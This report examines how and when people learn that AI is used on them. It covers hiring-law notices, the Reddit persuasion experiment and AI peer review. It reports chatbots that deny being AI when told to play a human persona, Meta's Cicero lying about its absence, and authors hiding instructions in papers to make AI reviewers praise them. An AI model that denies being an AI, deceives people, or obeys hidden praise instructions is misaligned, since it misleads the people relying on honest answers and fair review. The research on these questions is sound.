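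The explanation that helps a person most may also be the easiest to exploit. In the Austrian case, the EU court suggested that a company might explain a decision by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. A refused borrower might learn that she would have qualified with two fewer late payments, which gives her something to check and a target. If people can fake their answers on a test, the same kind of explanation reveals the pass mark, and an applicant who learns that she missed it by three points knows how many more she needs to gain by faking next time.

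## Whether the required notices reach people

In autumn 2023, a few months after New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for the notices the law requires and found 13. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the search and explains why the low number doesn't prove that employers were breaking the law.

### Looking for a notice

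The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined applicant might. They also looked for bias audits, which employers that use these tools must publish every year to show how applicants of different sexes and races fare. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Students looking for a notice clicked through 17 pages on average, often without finding one. Employers had put the information in page footers, careers FAQs and downloadable PDFs, among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be bias audits were audits. In some apparent notices, the company stated that it did not use such tools. Only three of the real notices mentioned the types of data the tool used.

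The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the findings apply more to professional jobs than to warehouse or shop jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

### Why silence is not a breach

The compliance rate depends on how many employers the law covers. If it covered only the 12 employers that posted notices for jobs in the city, all of them complied. If it covered all 267, fewer than 5% had posted a notice. Nobody outside the companies can tell where the true rate falls between these extremes, because the law covers a tool only if it carries enough weight in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding no notice, which have very different consequences for applicants.

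| Why a search may find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? | Do applicants learn about the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| **It uses no such tool** | No | There is nothing to learn |
| **It has never heard of the law** | Yes, if the law covers its tool | Probably not |
| **It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool** | Only if it is wrong | Probably not |
| **It is still waiting for an auditor** | Yes, if it already uses the tool | Perhaps |
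| **It has an audit but keeps it private** | Yes | Perhaps |
| **It sends the notice by email or post** | No | Yes |
| **It posted the documents where few people look** | Perhaps | Rarely |

Keeping an audit private can be rational, because an audit that shows one group doing much worse than another could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

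Employers that had posted an audit are a better group to check for missing notices, since most of them presumably thought the law might apply. Of these 18 employers, only 11 had also posted a notice that complied with the law as the researchers read it. But four of the 18 had no jobs open in the city at the time, and others may have sent their notices by email.

Consumer Reports, which worked with the researchers, emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. These companies responded to the law by not using AI on applicants, rather than by disclosing it.

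A longer search produced similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to November 2024, a search that took six people hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The researchers counted audits, not notices, so their figures are only indirect evidence of what applicants were told.

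### An agency that waits for complaints

New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. When auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

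Complaints are a poor way to detect missing notices even when the helpline works. An applicant who receives no notice usually doesn't know that a tool scored her, so she has no reason to complain. The department told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would probably have received few complaints whether or not employers complied. It declined a recommendation to find out why it had received so few complaints.

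The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The possible violations concerned the bias audits, such as their methods and the independence of the auditors, so they don't show whether applicants received notices. The 32 companies also came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the ACLU, of employers that had already published an audit, so the reviews would have missed a company that used a tool and published nothing.

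The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It would not commit to looking for violations that nobody had reported. This may change under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

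### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

A customer who misses a chatbot's label can still ask whether she is talking to a person, and Utah's law generally requires a business to disclose its AI only if she asks. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models answer that question truthfully. The researchers put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Hume's EVI, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's Chat V3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model answered each version ten times under each of 35 sets of background instructions, for 7,000 answers per model.

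| Background instructions | How often text models said they were AI |
|---|---|
| **Be a helpful assistant** | Nearly always, except EVI, which did so significantly less often |
| **Be a named person of a given age and sex** | Less than half the time, for most models |
| **Be that person and never break character** | Less often still |
| **Be that person and never say you are AI** | Less than 1.5% of the time, for every model |

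The second row matters most for ordinary businesses. A company may give its chatbot a human name and personality only to make it sound friendly, and end up with one that doesn't disclose that it's an AI. Longer descriptions of the character usually reduced disclosure further. For two of the models, Gausen and colleagues added an instruction to always disclose when asked, but the models still did so less than 25% of the time when other instructions told them to hide that they were AIs.

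For these rates, Gausen and colleagues counted both lies and evasive answers as failures to disclose. That seems fair, since a customer who asks and gets a joke still doesn't know the answer. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, but it agreed with human reviewers on 198 of the 200 they checked.

The characters were people like "Sarah, a 28-year-old female", and the longer descriptions gave them hobbies and had them answer survey questions. A shop would more likely describe a support agent who works for the company, and a model might step out of that role more readily. Each test was a single question in English, so the results don't show what happens when a customer asks again. The six models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

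GPT-4o and EVI were also tested with spoken questions. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI's results varied, so a company can't assume that a model that passes a written test will also pass by phone. A truthful answer is most useful on a phone call, because there is no screen to show a label. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to disclose, or adding a filter that recognizes the question and makes sure the customer gets a clear answer, but neither would help someone who doesn't think to ask.

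### Applicants who say nobody told them about a score

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses applicants for large employers. They say Eightfold collected personal data about them and scored them without the disclosures and consent that consumer-reporting law requires. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint also alleges that the software labels people, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before any human sees their application.

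ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* depends largely on whether Eightfold's "Match Score", which employers use to rank candidates, is a "consumer report" under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If it is, applicants are entitled to a permission request and an advance copy, as with any other consumer report. If it isn't, the act gives them no right to learn that the score exists. The plaintiffs also rely on two California laws, one on consumer reports and one on unfair competition.

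The applicants filed the case in a California state court, and Eightfold moved it to federal court in March. According to a timeline from AI CERTs, the company had until April 20 to ask the judge to dismiss the case. At the start of October, Mills (2026) still described it in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* as a test of the consumer-report theory, so the allegations appear to be unresolved.

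Eightfold had also produced a bias audit under New York's law. Such an audit shows how groups of applicants fare, so Kistler and Bhaumik couldn't have learned from it how the software had rated them.

### A request without a useful answer

D.K., the Deaf employee who sought a promotion at Intuit, had a different problem, since she already knew about the interview software and asked for help before using it. Her allegations are part of a complaint that the ACLU and other groups filed on March 19, 2025, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Public Justice, 2025). Hirevue has denied the allegations (New England Biz Law Update, 2025). Neither agency appears to have announced an outcome.

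D.K. says she had also told Intuit's accessibility team, before she requested a captioner, that the platform might disadvantage deaf applicants. A perfect notice would have prompted her to make that request, which she did anyway. The failure she describes came after that, when Intuit told her the software had subtitles and she couldn't find any. Someone could have caught this by checking the interview for subtitles.

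A notice therefore helps a disabled applicant only if it directs her to someone who can change the assessment and who answers before it starts. New York's notice period of about two weeks could leave time for this, but the law sets no deadline for answering accommodation requests. If an applicant asks what data the tool collects, the employer can wait until two weeks after the test to reply.

Even granting D.K.'s request might not have been enough. She wanted a human captioner so that she could follow the instructions and questions, according to HR Dive. A captioner would not have changed how the software transcribed her own speech. The complaint cites research in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. If an AI scored the transcript, D.K. also needed another accommodation, such as a person to judge the recording.

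D.K. thinks people at Intuit looked at her results. Writing for the ACLU of Oklahoma, she said the advice to practise active listening showed that whoever interpreted the results didn't understand how Deaf people communicate. If she is right, human involvement after the interview didn't make up for the help she didn't get during it.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies, audits or complaints shows how many applicants read a notice, how many then refused to be evaluated by AI, or how many asked for an accommodation and got one. Employers could count the requests they receive, but New York's law doesn't require them to publish the number.

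Research on other disclosures gives little reason to expect that many people will read the notices. Wright and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every relevant privacy policy would take a person hundreds of hours a year. They also cite a field experiment in which job advertisements that promised equal opportunity drew fewer applications from minority job seekers. A notice about AI might similarly discourage some of the people it is meant to protect, though nobody seems to have tested this with the notices the law requires.

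If figures on refusals appear, they will be hard to interpret without knowing what alternatives people had. In the hiring experiment in the Philippines, far more applicants avoided the AI when they could choose a human interviewer than when their only alternative was to abandon the interview. A New York employer that offers applicants no alternative might therefore record almost no refusals, even if many of them objected to the AI. The published audits also don't compare the tool's fairness with a human recruiter's, so applicants couldn't use them to make an informed choice between the two.

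There is no evidence that legally required notices have increased gaming in hiring systems now in use, but none of these studies tested for it. An employer could compare scores from before and after it began giving notice, and check whether the later scores still predicted job performance. It would also need a comparison group, such as applicants in another city who were not given notice, because people were learning more about AI over the same period.

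A notice that few people see would have too small an effect to detect. If one applicant in twenty read the notice and rated herself 0.25 points more analytical, as people did in one experiment on the AI assessment effect, the average for all applicants would rise by about 0.01 points. So a useful study would have to start with employers that put the notice in the interview invitation, where applicants are likely to see it.

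## Cases in which people were told afterwards

Researchers may sometimes deceive the people they study and explain later, but only under strict conditions. An employer that told an applicant about its use of AI only after rejecting them would not meet most of those conditions. Outside the laboratory, people have often learned late that an AI was used on them, and sometimes from someone other than the person or organization that used it.

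### When researchers may deceive people

In the United States, a review board, the committee that approves research on people, can let researchers leave information out of the consent process. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets five conditions:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably do it with full consent.
- They use identifiable data only if they could not practicably do without them.
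- The omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Participants get additional relevant information afterwards, "whenever appropriate".

The University of Pittsburgh applies these conditions to any study that misleads people about its purpose. It also lets the board drop the debriefing if explaining the deception would cause unreasonable harm.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code, reproduced in Texas State University's *Research Ethics*, allows psychologists to deceive people only if the study is expected to have significant value and no honest method would work. They may not deceive people if they expect the research to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let people withdraw their data.

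A debriefing has to explain the deception and address its effects. *Use of debriefing in the consent process*, guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, asks researchers to explain in plain terms what they studied, how and why they deceived people, and whom to contact with concerns. An older version of the psychologists' code, quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, also asks them to try to correct any misconceptions the study created. The companion page, *Principle E*, says researchers must be ready to repair any harm.

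### Could an employer meet these conditions?

If an employer has an AI score its interviews and tells applicants only when it rejects them, the employer isn't doing research, so the rules for research don't apply. They are still a useful standard for judging what it did.

| Condition | Could the employer meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Minimal risk** | Doubtful, because an applicant can lose a job |
| **No practicable honest method** | For the scoring formula, perhaps. For the AI's existence, hardly |
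| **No harm to rights or welfare** | No, if the law requires advance notice or the applicant needed an accommodation |
| **An explanation afterwards** | Yes, easily |
| **Withdrawal of data** | Partly. It can delete the score, but the job may have gone to someone else |

The employer would have most trouble showing that it had to hide its use of AI. Announcing the AI interviewer did not ruin recruitment in the Philippines, and in Kenya almost all the loss of accuracy came from revealing the formula. The Kenyan result might justify withholding the formula until afterwards, but an employer would need a different argument for hiding the AI.

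The ethics code for psychologists comes close to allowing consent afterwards in one case. They normally need permission before they record someone's voice or image, but the section of the code in LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics* makes an exception for studies that involve deception, if people consent at the debriefing to the use of the recording. People consent only to its later use, since the recording has already been made. An employer could similarly record an interview, then tell the applicant about the AI and run it on the recording only if she agrees. She would have answered without adapting to the AI and could still refuse it, although she might worry that refusing would count against her. She would also have had no time to arrange an accommodation.

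### An experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum banned AI-written comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers say that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They also say they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

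*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three kinds of comments. Some were generic. Others used guesses about the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had made from their posting history. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had previously persuaded people. For each post, the software wrote sixteen replies, had an AI pick the most promising, and posted it after a random delay. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments, which received 137 "deltas", the forum's mark for a comment that changed someone's mind.

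The researchers told the forum's moderators on March 17, after the study had ended, and the moderators told users on April 26. Someone who had argued with one of the accounts in November waited about five months to be told. Under the American code, the researchers should have explained the study to users by the end of data collection. The moderators' public post listed the accounts, so people who saw it could check whether they had argued with one, but it couldn't reach people who had stopped reading the forum.

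Users had to reconsider who was speaking as well as the arguments. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and found that 65% appealed to personal experience. AI labels barely changed the effect of arguments in the persuasion experiments, but disclosing that the commenters were AI would probably have mattered more on Reddit, because a personal account is evidence only if a real person had the experience.

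### What the disclosure set off

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", they wrote, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Trust came up repeatedly in the roughly 1,500 comments under their announcement. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still believe they were talking to humans there. Such a loss of trust could harm even users who never encountered one of the accounts.

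The university at first defended the project. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the findings would be out of proportion to their importance. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee. Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. A data-protection official told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling of users.

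The researchers then decided not to publish. This was a little like letting every participant withdraw their data, except that the researchers made the choice for them. It also meant that the public got much less of the knowledge that was supposed to justify deceiving users.

The researchers could have asked the moderators beforehand without revealing the accounts to the people they argued with. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and the Zurich ethics committee now plans to coordinate with online communities before such studies. Moderators can't consent for each user, but they can refuse a bad design or insist on a prompt debriefing. They might well have refused this design, which would have been a reason to change it.

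Other researchers have studied hidden persuasion with people who agreed to take part. Participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gave informed consent but did not learn whether their partner was a human or an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) told 3,160 American voters that they might encounter persuasive information. They then had a chatbot quietly argue with some of them about a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

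Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Most of the gap is probably due to how rarely the subject came up and how briefly the chatbot mentioned it, so it is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure. But the experiment shows that researchers can give participants a general warning and still study covert persuasion. Its ethics statement describes the consent but doesn't mention a debriefing, and participants would have needed one to learn that the chatbot had argued against their own position.

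### Koko and the ratings nobody published

Koko is an online service where people in distress get supportive messages from other users. In January 2023, its cofounder Rob Morris made public a test in which the people writing those messages could have the AI model GPT-3 draft a reply, then edit, send or discard it. Gizmodo Australia reported that 30,000 messages were AI-assisted, and Morris said they had gone to about 4,000 people.

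Morris wrote on Twitter that recipients rated messages written with a machine's help significantly higher than messages written by humans alone (p < .001), and that response times had halved. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him as adding that the approach "didn't work" once people learned of the machine's part in the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people, and that those people thought much less of the messages when they found out.

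Morris later corrected his account, saying that the people who "learned" of the AI's involvement were himself and his team, according to Lethbridge (2023), in *Stephen*. In Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he says that every AI-assisted message included a notice to the recipient that Koko Bot had helped. He told Gizmodo that the messages felt better to him when he could sense that they were more human-written.

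The case therefore offers no comparison of recipients' ratings before and after they knew. Morris gave no average ratings, and the p-value shows only that the difference was unlikely to be chance, not how large it was. He also had no official data to share, according to Kowatek's *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users*, a repost of a news report. If anything, the case suggests that people can value a message that carries an AI notice, though some recipients may not have realized that "Koko Bot" could have written most of it.

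Koko is still a poor model for disclosure. The notice came with the message, so recipients could not decline AI help before reading it. Morris said Koko's clinical advisers would discuss ethics review for future work.

### Cicero's opponents

In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people who did not know which player was the AI. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than once. Only one player voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game. After the experiment, the players learned which opponent had been Cicero.

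The secrecy had a scientific purpose. People tend to cooperate less with a player they know is an AI, and a Diplomacy player without allies usually loses. If Cicero had been labelled as an AI, its results would have reflected the other players' attitudes to AI as well as its skill.

The disclosure seems to have caused far less anger than the one on Reddit. Diplomacy players expect opponents to lie about alliances, and only a game was at stake. But it is not clear that they had agreed to be misled about whether an opponent was human. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that an outage once kept Cicero from playing for ten minutes. When another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. That lie had nothing to do with strategy, and an organizer who asked players to accept anonymous AI opponents could have ruled it out beforehand.

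### Authors who found AI in their reviews

In late 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an AI had written some of the peer reviews of his paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that he asked for help on social media and that the detection company Pangram scanned all 75,800 of the conference's reviews, classifying 21% as fully AI-generated.

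ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI, but many authors seem to have learned of it from this scan, if at all. They also couldn't be sure that the scan was right about the reviews they received. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, while the other classified only 5% as AI-generated and 61% as AI-refined, a middle category. The detectors differ mainly in how they separate reviews that an AI polished from reviews that it wrote, a distinction that would matter to authors.

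ICLR told authors to confidentially report reviews they had received that contained false claims or invented references, and to include evidence. Reporting could still help them, because the conference had not yet made its final decisions. But the remedy was aimed at faulty reviews, so an author whose AI-written review contained no obvious errors had weaker grounds for a complaint.

### Gaming an AI that nobody announced

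Some authors tried to influence AI reviewers before being told that AI would evaluate their work. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers containing hidden instructions meant to make AI reviewers praise them. The papers came from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Japan Times. One professor defended the practice to Nikkei as a way to counter "lazy reviewers" who used AI despite bans, iAfrica reported. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes an author as saying he got the idea from a social media post. One of his submissions was later rejected for containing hidden instructions.

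These authors gamed an AI reviewer that nobody had told them about and that the rules often prohibited. Under the model of belief and gaming, they did so because hiding a line of text takes almost no effort, so it can seem worthwhile even to an author who thinks an AI reviewer is unlikely. Secrecy discourages gaming most when gaming takes a lot of effort, as when an applicant has to rehearse for a week.

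The case shows that secrecy does not always prevent gaming, but secrecy may still reduce it. Seventeen papers are very few, although the search could find only those whose public drafts still contained the text. More authors might have tried this if conferences had announced that AI would review every paper.

Authors can also game an AI reviewer without breaking any rule. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had an AI rewrite each paper using its text and an AI-written review of it. Across 60 papers, rewriting raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without any new scientific work. These reviews are the kind of detailed explanation that people receive after an assessment, so telling people afterwards can help them game the next one.

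### Can manipulation do any good?

Gans (2025), in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, models what happens when authors can hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers and human reviewers can hand their work to an AI. If AI reviews take little effort but are poor, reviewers may delegate everything, and the system stops separating good papers from bad. Manipulation can then help, provided the organizers catch some of it but not too much.

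Suppose that, under AI review, a strong paper has a 60% chance of acceptance and a weak one has a 10% chance. Hiding an instruction to the AI in either paper raises its chance to 90%, but the organizers reject any paper in which they find one.

| Share of hidden instructions caught | Chance of acceptance with one | Who uses one |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 72% | Authors of strong and weak papers |
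| **50%** | 45% | Authors of weak papers only |
| **95%** | 4.5% | Nobody |

In the middle row, a hidden instruction is a sign of a weak paper. In Gans's model, this leads reviewers to read some papers themselves instead of always delegating to AI, which can keep peer review working. Once AI reviews are reasonably good, this benefit disappears and strict detection is best.

The risk of getting caught, rather than ignorance of the AI, restrains authors in the model. An employer worried about gaming may likewise protect its test better by checking for faked answers than by hiding the AI, especially if applicants already suspect one.

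### Secret checks on reviewers

Conferences have also used hidden checks to catch reviewers who use AI. The *Intro LLM Policy* of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) explains that reviewers and authors declared beforehand whether they would accept AI assistance in reviewing. Some reviewers worked under a rule that banned AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hidden check found 506 of them had used it anyway, in 795 reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by people who had broken the rule.

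The check was easy to evade, and the public knew about it for almost the whole review period. It still caught hundreds of people, so publicity did not make it useless. Nobody knows how many others read about it and took precautions.

The organizers of another conference, NeurIPS, said less about a similar check in 2026. They told The Transmitter that discussing it in detail would make it less effective (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). The secrecy misled a reviewer, the computer scientist Sören Auer, who found hidden text in a paper, assumed that its authors were cheating, and initially recommended rejection. He reversed his recommendation after finding the same thing in a second paper. The organizers explained the check to reviewers who noticed it, but a reviewer who found only one example and never asked could have penalized innocent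 authors.

### Which cases become known

People outside Koko learned about its test because the founder posted about it. Meta published its own experiment, and the Zurich researchers contacted the moderators. Pangram could scan ICLR's reviews because the conference makes them public, which most journals don't. An employer that scores applicants with AI and sends them a form letter leaves no similar public record. These cases therefore can't show how often AI evaluates or persuades people who never find out, or how often people are told late and don't complain.

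These cases also distort how people's reactions appear. Morris's posts drew more than 8 million views, about 2,000 for every person who had received an AI-assisted message, so most of the outrage probably came from onlookers. The cases do show that late disclosure can damage trust in a whole community, and that the person disclosing it can get the facts wrong.

### What people say they want

Surveys include people who have no grievance to publicize. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. This result supports telling people whether they are dealing with AI or a person. When Consumer Reports asked Americans in 2024 about AI that helps decide who gets a job interview, 83% said they would want to know what information about them the AI had used, and 91% would want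 a way to correct mistakes. People can use this kind of information mainly after an assessment, though they would also need some of it beforehand to spot a barrier.

Scientists' views of AI reviewers seem to depend on how the reviews are introduced. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR's 2025 reviewers opposed official AI-generated reviews. Yet *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AAAI conference openly provided such reviews alongside human ones, survey respondents found them helpful and preferred them to human reviews on several criteria. The survey received 5,834 responses, but it was optional, and people more readily welcome AI reviews that supplement human judgment than ones that secretly replace it.

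None of these surveys asked people whether they would rather learn about an AI before or after it evaluated them. Most people would presumably want both if there were no downside. Asking about the trade-off would be more useful. For example, a survey could ask applicants whether they would accept learning the scoring rules only with their result if that made the test harder to fake.
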